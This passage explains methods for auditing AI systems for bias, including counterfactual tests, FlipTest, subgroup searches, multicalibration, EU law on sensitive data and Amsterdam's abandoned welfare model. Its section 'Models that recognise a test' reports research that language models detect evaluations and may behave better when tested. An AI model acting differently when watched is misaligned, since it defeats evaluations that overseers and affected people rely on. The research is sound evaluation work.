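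"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its method on a survey of 21,790 American law students. One version calculated how far each student's entrance-exam score and earlier grades were above or below what their race and sex would predict, then used these differences to predict first-year grades. Its typical error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 of a model that used all the information, including race and sex. Some of that increase may not be a real loss, because the researchers believed that first-year grades were biased. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but its predictions still shifted when the researchers changed a student's race in their causal model.

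Differences from a group's expected score average to zero within the group, so this version gives every race about the same average prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the whole approach largely amounts to demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The disagreement matters because a tester can check demographic parity without a causal model.

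### Matching people with FlipTest

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, offer a way to detect proxies without a causal model. Instead of editing one field, their method pairs each member of one group with a similar member of another and compares the decisions. It chooses the pairs so that the people in them are as alike as possible overall, a technique called optimal transport. With $x_i$ for a woman's record, $f(x_i)$ for the record of the man paired with her and $c$ for a measure of how different two records are, it minimises

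$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c\big(x_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

FlipTest pairs each woman with a different man. Suppose the lender has 100 women and 100 men, and knows only whether each person took a career break. The best pairing matches ten of the women who took a break with the ten men who did, and the 60 women without a break with 60 men without one. The remaining 30 women all took breaks, but they must be paired with men who did not. The lender rejects these 30 women and approves their counterparts. FlipTest would list the women and report that career breaks distinguished them from the men.

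Finding the exact best pairing is slow on large datasets. Exact pairings are also unstable, because a person's counterpart can change a lot when the rest of the sample changes. Black and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn a record from one group into a plausible record from the other.

The FlipTest paper tests its method on Chicago data about people's risk of involvement in a shooting, using a model deliberately biased to rely on drug arrests. The model marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only four had white counterparts whom it marked as high risk. FlipTest correctly identified drug arrests as the feature that differed most within the mismatched pairs.

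The test's result depends on how the tester measures similarity, such as how many years of experience count as much as one extra qualification. The result also doesn't prove that group membership caused a difference in treatment. In a made-up hiring dataset, the rejected women with successful male counterparts had much less work experience than those men, which may be a good reason for rejecting them. The neural network that maps one group onto another also introduces errors. When Black and colleagues used it to map a group onto an identical group, which should have changed nothing, decisions differed for 167 people in one direction and 148 in the other.

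### Unequal accuracy

The input test compares a system's outputs with each other, not with the correct answers, so it can fail to detect that a system makes more mistakes for one group. In the earlier example of a medical test with evenly spread scores from 0 to 100, illness began above 50 in group A and above 40 in group B. A model that ignores the group and uses a threshold of 50 for everyone has a flip rate of zero, but it misses one in six of the ill people in B.

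A model that knows the group and uses the right threshold for each makes no mistakes. Yet changing the group field changes the diagnosis for everyone with a score between 40 and 50, a flip rate of 10%. The worse model would do better on this test. This problem arises in medicine, where researchers often accept race or sex as relevant information. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) makes this point and gives prostate cancer screening as one example.

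The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, although it needs correct labels. FlipTest can be combined with it by pairing only people with the same recorded outcome. The FlipTest paper does this for Black people recorded as low risk in the Chicago data. The biased model wrongly marked 5,002 of them as high risk, and for 499 of these it marked the white counterpart as low risk. But the recorded outcomes came from an earlier risk score rather than from what later happened to people, so this comparison would not reveal bias in that score.

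### Signals that carry more than one message

Testers usually signal race or sex with a name, but names convey other things too. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about a person's social class and criminal record. Names also go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest a person's age. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used names to signal race in an audit of language models, and acknowledge that they could not separate race from class. They add that names differ in how foreign they seem, and that some models may barely register the signal. A test could then show no bias because the names signalled race too weakly.

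Testers can reduce these problems by choosing names for each group that suggest a similar class and age, and by stating the applicant's age and education. They can also include names that suggest a working-class white person. If applicants with those names fare as badly as applicants with names that suggest a Black person, class may explain much of the result. Asking the model separately which group each name suggests also helps.

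Pictures are harder to change cleanly, as the unwanted beards in the earlier experiment with generated faces showed, so people should check the edited pictures before a tester relies on them. Editing also misses problems that begin in the camera. If software darkens the skin in a well-exposed photograph, the picture may keep detail that a camera would have lost when photographing a person with dark skin in poor light. Testing the whole system, including the camera, requires new photographs of real people.

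Some swaps produce impossible records, such as a man who has given birth. A system may respond strangely to such a record because it has never seen one. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives a simple logical example. Suppose an employer stores sex in two fields, $m$ for male and $f$ for female, exactly one of which is true. The model hires people according to

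$$(m \land g)\lor(f\land g)$$

where $g$ means that the applicant is well qualified, $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The model hires every well-qualified man and woman, so it is fair. But if a tester changes $m$ from true to false for a qualified man and forgets to change $f$, the model rejects him. The tester would then report sex discrimination that cannot happen to any real applicant. The remedy is to change linked fields together and discard impossible combinations.

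A swap can also change more about a person than the tester intended. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, considers a study that sends a man and a woman to a job interview in the same dress. Only the man is breaking a social convention, so a difference in treatment may not be a response to sex alone. To choose a fair comparison, the tester has to know how people in that society expect men and women to dress.

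### Missing attributes and opposite effects

A tester can only swap attributes that somebody has thought of, so a résumé test that varies only names will not reveal that a system penalises people with a disability or a gap in their employment. Automatic searches can look for disadvantaged groups that nobody has identified.

Opposite effects can cancel out in the net gap, even for an attribute that the tester does vary. The flip rate reveals these effects, but not which members of the group benefit and which lose out.

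Black and colleagues applied FlipTest to made-up hiring data in which applicants had only two features, work experience and hair length. The model was meant to hire men and women at equal rates. The women who were hired while their male counterparts were rejected tended to have much longer hair than the women who were rejected while their counterparts were hired. The model had used hair length as a proxy for being a woman, so it helped long-haired women at the expense of short-haired ones. A tester who looked only at the overall hiring rates could have missed this.

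### Wording and context in language models

A language model's answer can depend on any part of the prompt, so a test result may hold only for similar prompts. In the 2025 hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, for example, gaps between groups appeared only when the prompt included realistic details about the company.

A chance difference between samples can look like an effect of wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. But the Black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. Those applications had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points. Asking the models to submit their decisions as software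 commands instead of text also made no clear difference.

These results suggest that realistic context may matter more than small changes in wording, though the wording test covered only hiring. An employer should therefore test a model with its own instructions, job descriptions and output format, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier using this activity had an AUROC above 0.7, where random guessing would score 0.5.

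Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values affect answers that should not depend on them. Adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models. But the study did not measure bias against groups of people, and an explicit note is a much stronger cue than a suspicious-looking pair of résumés. Without the note, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test, although the published summaries of a model's reasoning may leave such signs out.

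*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Knecht and others found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Nayan and others found that a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to act on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason for caution, but does not by itself invalidate a test.

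The recognition rate also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Li and colleagues found that a question that detects awareness well in one model can do little better than chance in another. When models described the purpose of Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests in their own words, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness. When asked to choose the purpose from a list, the models picked a fairness test for 70% of these requests, but they also picked it for 74% of similar requests that did not vary race.

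The best protection is to make the test look like ordinary work. An employer could take real applications, change the names, and send both versions of each at different times among its normal requests. Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also adjust that activity. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and others trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

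### Can one change a person's race or sex and nothing else?

These repairs still assume that it makes sense to ask how a system would have treated the same person if their race or sex had been different. Some philosophers and legal scholars reject that assumption.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) is named after a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. Experiments that vary the names on résumés work in much the same way. Kohler-Hausmann argues that defining discrimination by such experiments confuses race with its signs, such as skin colour or a name. In her view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created racial categories and gave those signs their meaning. Calling an action discriminatory also means judging it wrong, which requires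 a view of what fair treatment would be, given that history.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to causal models such as those used for counterfactual fairness. These models assume that a single cause can be changed while the others keep working as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to being Catholic. A particular Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave up Mass and attended a Saturday service at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, because going to Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a separate effect of it.

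In a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The rates were about equal within departments, and the overall gap arose because more women applied to the more competitive ones. Swapping the sex on an application to a particular department would probably have revealed little. A causal model would treat the choice of department as an effect of sex, and researchers could then decide whether that effect was fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of subjects such as mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so removing that association leaves no separate trait of "sex" to switch.

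Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that switching a person's race while leaving the rest unchanged makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to switch, and if race is a product of social relations, it can't vary independently of them. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't rule out counterfactuals, but they ask researchers who use them to state what they take race to be, which facts about a person they hold constant, and why.

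One reply is that a test doesn't need to change anybody's race. Kusner and colleagues suggest that an experiment with names changes how an employer perceives the applicant. Weinberger improves on this by pointing out that the experimenter changes only a signal and doesn't need to know what anyone thought. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter could list an original as a forgery and see whether buyers offer less. The value people place on authenticity is a social creation, but the experiment would still show that it affects the price.

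This reply seems right for the kind of test described here. If a lender's software rejects an application under one name and accepts it under another, the name affected the decision, whatever race is. But Weinberger limits his argument to cases in which the decision-maker detects a person's race. That excludes indirect proxies, such as the postcodes banks have used to avoid lending in minority areas, and would also exclude the lender's rule about career breaks. He accepts that the test does not explain why discrimination is wrong, and that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes social and moral judgement as well as knowledge of causes.

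Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in their 2024 paper that associations with class may be part of what it means to perceive someone as Black. If a Black name makes an employer think of poverty, a researcher might treat that association as contamination and choose names that suggest the same class. But if the association is part of how the employer perceives race, removing it would leave out some of the discrimination that applicants face.

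Identical arrest records can also reflect different amounts of offending. In the earlier example of drug offences, police made an arrest for 10% of the crimes in one group and 20% in the other, so two arrests would correspond, on average, to 20 offences in the first group and ten in the second. If a risk tool gave the same score to a person from each group with two arrests, it would pass the input test but overestimate the second person's offending relative to the first's. Whether they should get the same score depends on what one thinks is fair to people whom the police treat differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the conclusions of studies such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's rest on moral judgements as well as on the experiment, and that researchers should defend those judgements openly. They do not reject the conclusions themselves.

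### What a pass or a fail shows

A pass is evidence that a particular signal had little effect on a system's decisions for the kinds of inputs and prompts tested. Larger tests can rule out smaller effects. If none of 1,000 representative pairs produces a different decision, the true flip rate is probably below 0.3%. In follow-up work, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a disadvantage for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions in hiring rankings. The smallest disadvantage they could detect was 0.132 positions in lending rankings and 0.232 in emergency care rankings.

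A system can pass a counterfactual input test and still be less accurate for some groups or produce unequal outcomes. Passing may not protect a company in court. Black and colleagues noted in 2019 that American rules on disparate impact and British rules on indirect discrimination do not require proof that a protected attribute caused the outcome.

A failed test shows that the signal changed some decisions, provided the difference is too large to be chance and the inputs are realistic. If the signal was a name, the tester still has to find out whether race, class or something else about the name was responsible. A failure does not show where in the data or the design the effect began, or how large the gap is among real applicants. It also doesn't show whether the difference is unfair, since there may be a good reason for a medical model to use a patient's sex. Such a reason is much harder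 to find for a loan or a job, so a clear failure there should normally be enough to make the owner stop and investigate.

The lender in the first example would pass the test, because its software does not use sex directly. The lender would still have to explain why it approves 90% of men and 60% of women. To defend the rule, it would need evidence that people who have taken a career break are substantially less likely to repay, and that no other measure would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

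## How can disadvantaged groups be found when nobody knows where to look?

The lender with the career-break rule could find its gap by comparing approval rates for men and women, because sex is an obvious attribute to check. Some gaps affect only people with a particular combination of traits, and checking one attribute at a time can miss them completely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme example of a model that, in a population split evenly by race and sex, approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

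| Approval rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can look fair by race and by sex yet never approve a Black woman or a white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen without anyone intending it. They found similar gaps for combinations of attributes after applying standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later work in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations.

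Demanding equal results for every possible group would be hopeless, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can describe, and they weight each gap by the size of the group. With $\alpha$ for the group's share of the population and $\beta$ for the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, they require

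$$\alpha\,\beta\le\gamma$$

for a chosen limit $\gamma$. A gap of 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts the same as a gap of 5 points in a group that makes up 10%. Small groups therefore get less protection, partly because their rates are harder to measure.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that checking a large family of such groups is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no fast solution guaranteed to work every time. Practical tools therefore rely on shortcuts that usually work.

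### Searching combinations of attributes

When the data are in a table, a search program needs each person's attributes, the correct answer and the model's prediction. It returns groups that are easy to understand, such as "men under 25".

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe one such program, Slice Finder. Its main search works as follows:

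1. It divides numerical attributes such as age into ranges.
2. It forms every group that a single attribute value defines and compares the model's average loss in each group with the loss for everyone else.
3. It reports the groups in which the loss is both substantially and statistically significantly higher.
4. It divides the remaining groups by adding a second attribute, then a third, until it has found as many problem groups as the user asked for.

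To judge whether a difference is substantial, it calculates an effect size, where $\sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from person to person inside and outside the group:

$$\frac{\text{average loss inside}-\text{average loss outside}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{inside}}^2+\sigma_{\text{outside}}^2)/2}}$$

In a model that predicted income from census records, the average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. For people with doctorates, the loss was 0.56 and the effect size 0.33. Few people investigating unfairness would start with men or people with doctorates. The program finds groups for which a model predicts badly, but someone still has to decide whether the errors disadvantage them.

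*Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) criticizes Slice Finder because it stops dividing a group once it has reported it, so it can report a group with moderately bad results and miss a subgroup with much worse ones. The paper's method, DivExplorer, examines every combination of attributes that describes a group above a minimum size. It uses fast algorithms that retailers use to find products often bought together, and can measure 100,000 groups in about a dozen seconds.

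They tried it on the COMPAS records, counting only high scores as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate was 9% overall but 68% for men under 25 with more than three prior offences. The test statistic they report implies that the 68% comes from only about two dozen people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 87%, though even 49% is more than five times the overall rate.

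DivExplorer also divides a group's gap among its attributes with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the false positive rate is 10 points above average for young people, 20 points above for people with many prior offences, and 50 points above for people with both traits. Youth adds 10 points when counted first and 30 when counted second, so its share is the average, 20 points. The share for prior offences, calculated the same way, is 30 points. In the COMPAS group, age and prior offences contributed about equally, and being male contributed little.

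A third method, bias scan (Zhang and Neill, 2016, *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*), looks for groups in which the model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. It can also group several values of the same attribute, such as "aged under 25 or over 60", which makes the search much larger. Four attributes with five values each define $(2^5-1)^4$ groups, or about 920,000. To avoid checking them all, the program finds the best set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next attribute, and continues until the result stops improving.

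After correcting for the number of prior offences in the COMPAS data, Zhang and Neill found that a model based on the scores overestimated the risk of reoffending for a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours. It predicted that 38% would reoffend, but the recorded figure was 21%. The group included only women with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. It is hard to see why the model would be wrong about women who scored 6 but not about those who scored 5 or 7, so part of this pattern may be chance.

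Zhang and Neill found no significant racial bias of this kind. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) later compared false positive rates instead and found a highly significant gap for Black defendants, with the strongest evidence for Black men. The two results are compatible, because equally reliable scores can produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. An auditor therefore has to choose which kind of error to search for, and may need to run more than one search.

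The output can be long and repetitive because many of the groups overlap. *Divisi* (2025) describes an interactive tool that lets analysts re-rank groups, refine them and see how they overlap. In a study with 13 practitioners, the tool helped uncover patterns that surprised them.

### False alarms and small groups

A search makes so many comparisons that some groups will look bad by luck. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 20 groups defined by one attribute, 180 defined by two and 960 defined by three:

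$$10\times 2+45\times 4+120\times 8=1{,}160$$

If the model treats everyone alike and the auditor tests each group at the usual 5% level, about 58 groups will still appear to have a problem, on average. Because the groups overlap, false alarms tend to cluster, so the number in any one search could be much higher or lower.

Disadvantages are harder to detect in small groups, since an error rate of 10% measured on 100 people is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Halving that uncertainty takes 400 people, and if the group makes up 1% of users, a random sample would need about 40,000 people to include that many. Recruiting members of the group directly is usually cheaper.

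The simplest way to guard against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This removes nearly all of them, but it also makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%. In a group of 100, 16 errors would raise an alarm in a single test, but with 1,160 tests it would take 24. A group whose true error rate is 20%, twice the normal rate, would reach 24 errors only about 19% of the time, so the correction would miss most such groups.

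Slice Finder uses a less strict rule, which is meant to limit false alarms to a chosen fraction of the groups it reports, such as 5%, rather than prevent them all. It starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery.

Bias scan estimates how high a group could score by chance. It repeatedly simulates outcomes as if the model's probabilities were correct, searches each simulated dataset the same way it searches the real data, and records the highest score. A group found in the real data counts as a finding only if its score is higher than nearly all of the simulated ones.

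The best check is to hold out half the data, search the other half, and test only the groups found there on the held-out half. If the search returns 60 groups, of which 58 are false alarms, only about three of the 58 should pass a test at the 5% level on the held-out half. The auditor can also correct for 60 tests instead of 1,160, so a group of 100 needs 21 errors to be flagged instead of 24. A group of that size with a true error rate of 20% would have at least 21 errors 44% of the time. However, the group needs enough members in both halves.

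Held-out data also give a more accurate estimate of the size of a gap, because a search tends to pick groups whose results looked unusually bad by chance. When Zhang and Neill held out half the data in several datasets, the gaps they had found in the first half were smaller in the held-out half, but in the same direction.

### Training a model to predict the errors

A second model, the auditor, can learn where the first one goes wrong. The method in *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) needs only the first model's predictions and a fairly small set of correctly labelled examples. It subtracts the label from each prediction and trains the auditor, a simple model, to predict the difference. If the auditor succeeds on new examples, the errors follow a pattern. The method then adjusts the original predictions and repeats the process until the auditor finds no further pattern.

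The goal, multiaccuracy, is that predictions should be right on average in every group the auditor can recognise. With $h(x)$ equal to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, $f(x)$ for the prediction, $y$ for the correct answer and $\alpha$ for a small tolerance, the requirement is

$$\big|E[h(x)\,(y-f(x))]\big|\le\alpha$$

Kim and colleagues trained a network to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, then audited it on the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*. The auditor received only a compressed description of each picture, without the person's sex or skin colour. In the first round, the portraits with the largest suspected errors showed women, both Black and white. In the second round, they all showed dark-skinned women. The pictures with the smallest suspected errors in the first round showed men in suits, which suggests that the network had learned to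 treat a suit as a sign of a man.

After the adjustments, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, or from about 35 errors to 11 among about 89 women tested. Retraining part of the original network reduced the rate further, to 6.8%, but this requires access to the network. On another collection of faces, the error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%.

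Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model gives half the members of a group an 80% risk when the true figure is 60%, and the other half a 20% risk when the true figure is 40%. The model is wrong about everyone in the group, but the average prediction and the average outcome are both 50%, so it is multiaccurate for this group.

Multicalibration rules this out by requiring predictions to be right within each range of scores as well as within each group. With $g(f(x))$ equal to 1 when the prediction falls in a given range and 0 otherwise, the requirement becomes

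$$\big|E[h(x)\,g(f(x))\,(y-f(x))]\big|\le\alpha$$

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that a model can meet this requirement for many large, overlapping groups without becoming much more complex than the rules that define the groups.

Early methods required users to list the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Meta that needs only a list of attributes, such as age and country. The method trains decision trees to correct the original model, using the model's prediction as an extra input, and repeats this until results on held-out data stop improving. Meta has used it on hundreds of models. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed a simpler correction on 24 of 27 models.

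Those results measure overall prediction quality and do not show which people benefited. The method may also correct a group's predictions without anyone learning that they were wrong. Like every search that compares predictions with labels, it treats the labels as true, so a multicalibrated model of arrests would still reproduce unequal policing.

### Finding failures in images and text

An image does not come with a list of what it shows, which can make a disadvantaged group hard to find. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may rely on the drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model often misses collapsed lungs in patients who have not been treated yet, but these patients are hard to identify as a group if hospital records do not show which X-rays include a drain.

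Programs that look for such failures are called slice discovery methods. One of them, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), uses a network that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar numbers. Domino groups inputs that have similar embeddings, correct labels and predictions. It then looks for the phrase that best fits each group with many errors.

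To test how often this works, the researchers created 1,235 cases from ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had a known group on which a model did badly, because examples of the group were rare, the model had learned a misleading association, or many of the labels were wrong. Domino found the known group in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Domino also produced the group's exact name in 35% of the cases. So when a search finds no disadvantaged group, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

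Newer methods try to find groups that are easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) works on models that first identify concepts a person would recognise, then use them to reach a decision. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong. For example, a skin-cancer model might repeatedly fail to detect an irregular border on one kind of mole. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) combines medical images with written reports and other records, then summarises what the failing cases have in common.

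A language model can also name what the failures have in common. A developer gives it descriptions of the failures and of similar cases that the system handled correctly, and asks how they differ. The answer may sound plausible but be wrong, so the developer should test it before acting on it. If the answer is "people wearing headscarves", the developer should collect new pictures of people with and without headscarves and compare the system's error rates on the two groups.

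### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

An auditor can sometimes find a pattern of errors without demographic data, as in the portrait experiment. But Kim and colleagues could measure the effect on darker-skinned women only because the test portraits had labels for sex and skin tone. Many organisations have no such labels for the people they serve.

Asking people is usually the best way to learn which groups they belong to, since they know this better than anyone who guesses. But some will refuse, often because they fear how the organisation will use the answer. Those who refuse may be treated differently from those who agree. Asking a random sample and following up carefully may be better than putting an optional question on every form.

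Analysts who cannot ask sometimes infer ethnicity from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose, with only two groups, that 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular postcode. The probability that someone with that surname and postcode is Black is

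$$\frac{0.4\times 3}{0.4\times 3+0.6\times 1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Wrong guesses about people's race can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from one area and 80% from another, whatever their race. Of 100 Black applicants, 80 live in the first area and 20 in the second. Of 100 white applicants, 20 live in the first and 80 in the second. The true approval rates are 56% for Black applicants and 74% for white applicants, a gap of 18 points. An analyst who assumes that everyone in the first area is Black and everyone in the second is white will report a gap of 30 points. If the analyst instead mislabels a random 20% of each group, the reported gap will be about 11 points. Both methods get one person in five wrong, so the accuracy of the guesses alone does not show how far off the result is.

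### What European law allows

Data protection law in the European Union strictly limits the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias detection, but only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced that exception with a broader one in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models.

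Organisations may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must limit and document access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and keep other parties from seeing them. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

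The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the exception to stay narrow, according to the National Law Review. The ban on sharing protects people from misuse, but it may make it difficult for outside researchers to repeat an audit. After deletion, an organisation that wants to check again may also have to collect the information again.

Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by other EU safety laws.

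### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's experience shows why an audit before launch isn't enough. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out social assistance applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 pieces of information and learned from past cases, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city analysed the model for bias by characteristics including age, country of birth and nationality.

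Some other authorities had done less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Early tests of Amsterdam's Smart Check found bias, and the city revised the model. But when the city tried it on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city eventually abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw could examine what happened because the city gave them several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applicants.

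A pilot can show that a correction made on old records does not carry over to new applicants, but it may be too small to find disadvantaged groups defined by a combination of attributes. In a pilot with 1,000 applications, a group that makes up 2% of applicants has 20 members, and an error rate of 10% among them is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. A city could detect a large gap between men and women in such a pilot, but probably not one that affected only older women born abroad, so it would need to keep collecting results after launch.

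### Combining a search with a counterfactual test

A search finds unequal results, and a counterfactual input test shows whether a particular signal helps to cause them. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 20% of all applicants. A search of half the applications suggests that it shortlists women over 50 much less often. The other half confirms this, with a rate of 13% among 500 such women.

The employer then reruns those 500 applications with some details changed. Replacing the women's names and titles with men's raises the rate from 13% to 14%. Restoring the original names and titles but changing the dates of birth and graduation to those of a younger person raises it to 18%. The tool is therefore responding mainly to signs of age. If neither change had made a difference, the employer would next examine possible proxies, such as career breaks or older qualifications, and check whether the tool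 predicted job performance less accurately for these women.

Sometimes the counterfactual test finds the problem first. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, changing an applicant's race reverses every decision, so the flip rate is 100%. Approval rates are still equal by race because the effects cancel out in the net gap.

An auditor can also search the results of a counterfactual test by recording whether each applicant's decision changed and looking for combinations of attributes where changes are common. For example, decisions might change for 3% of all applicants but 25% of those without a degree. Neither the test nor the search requires knowing the correct decisions, but the auditor needs held-out applications to confirm what the search finds.
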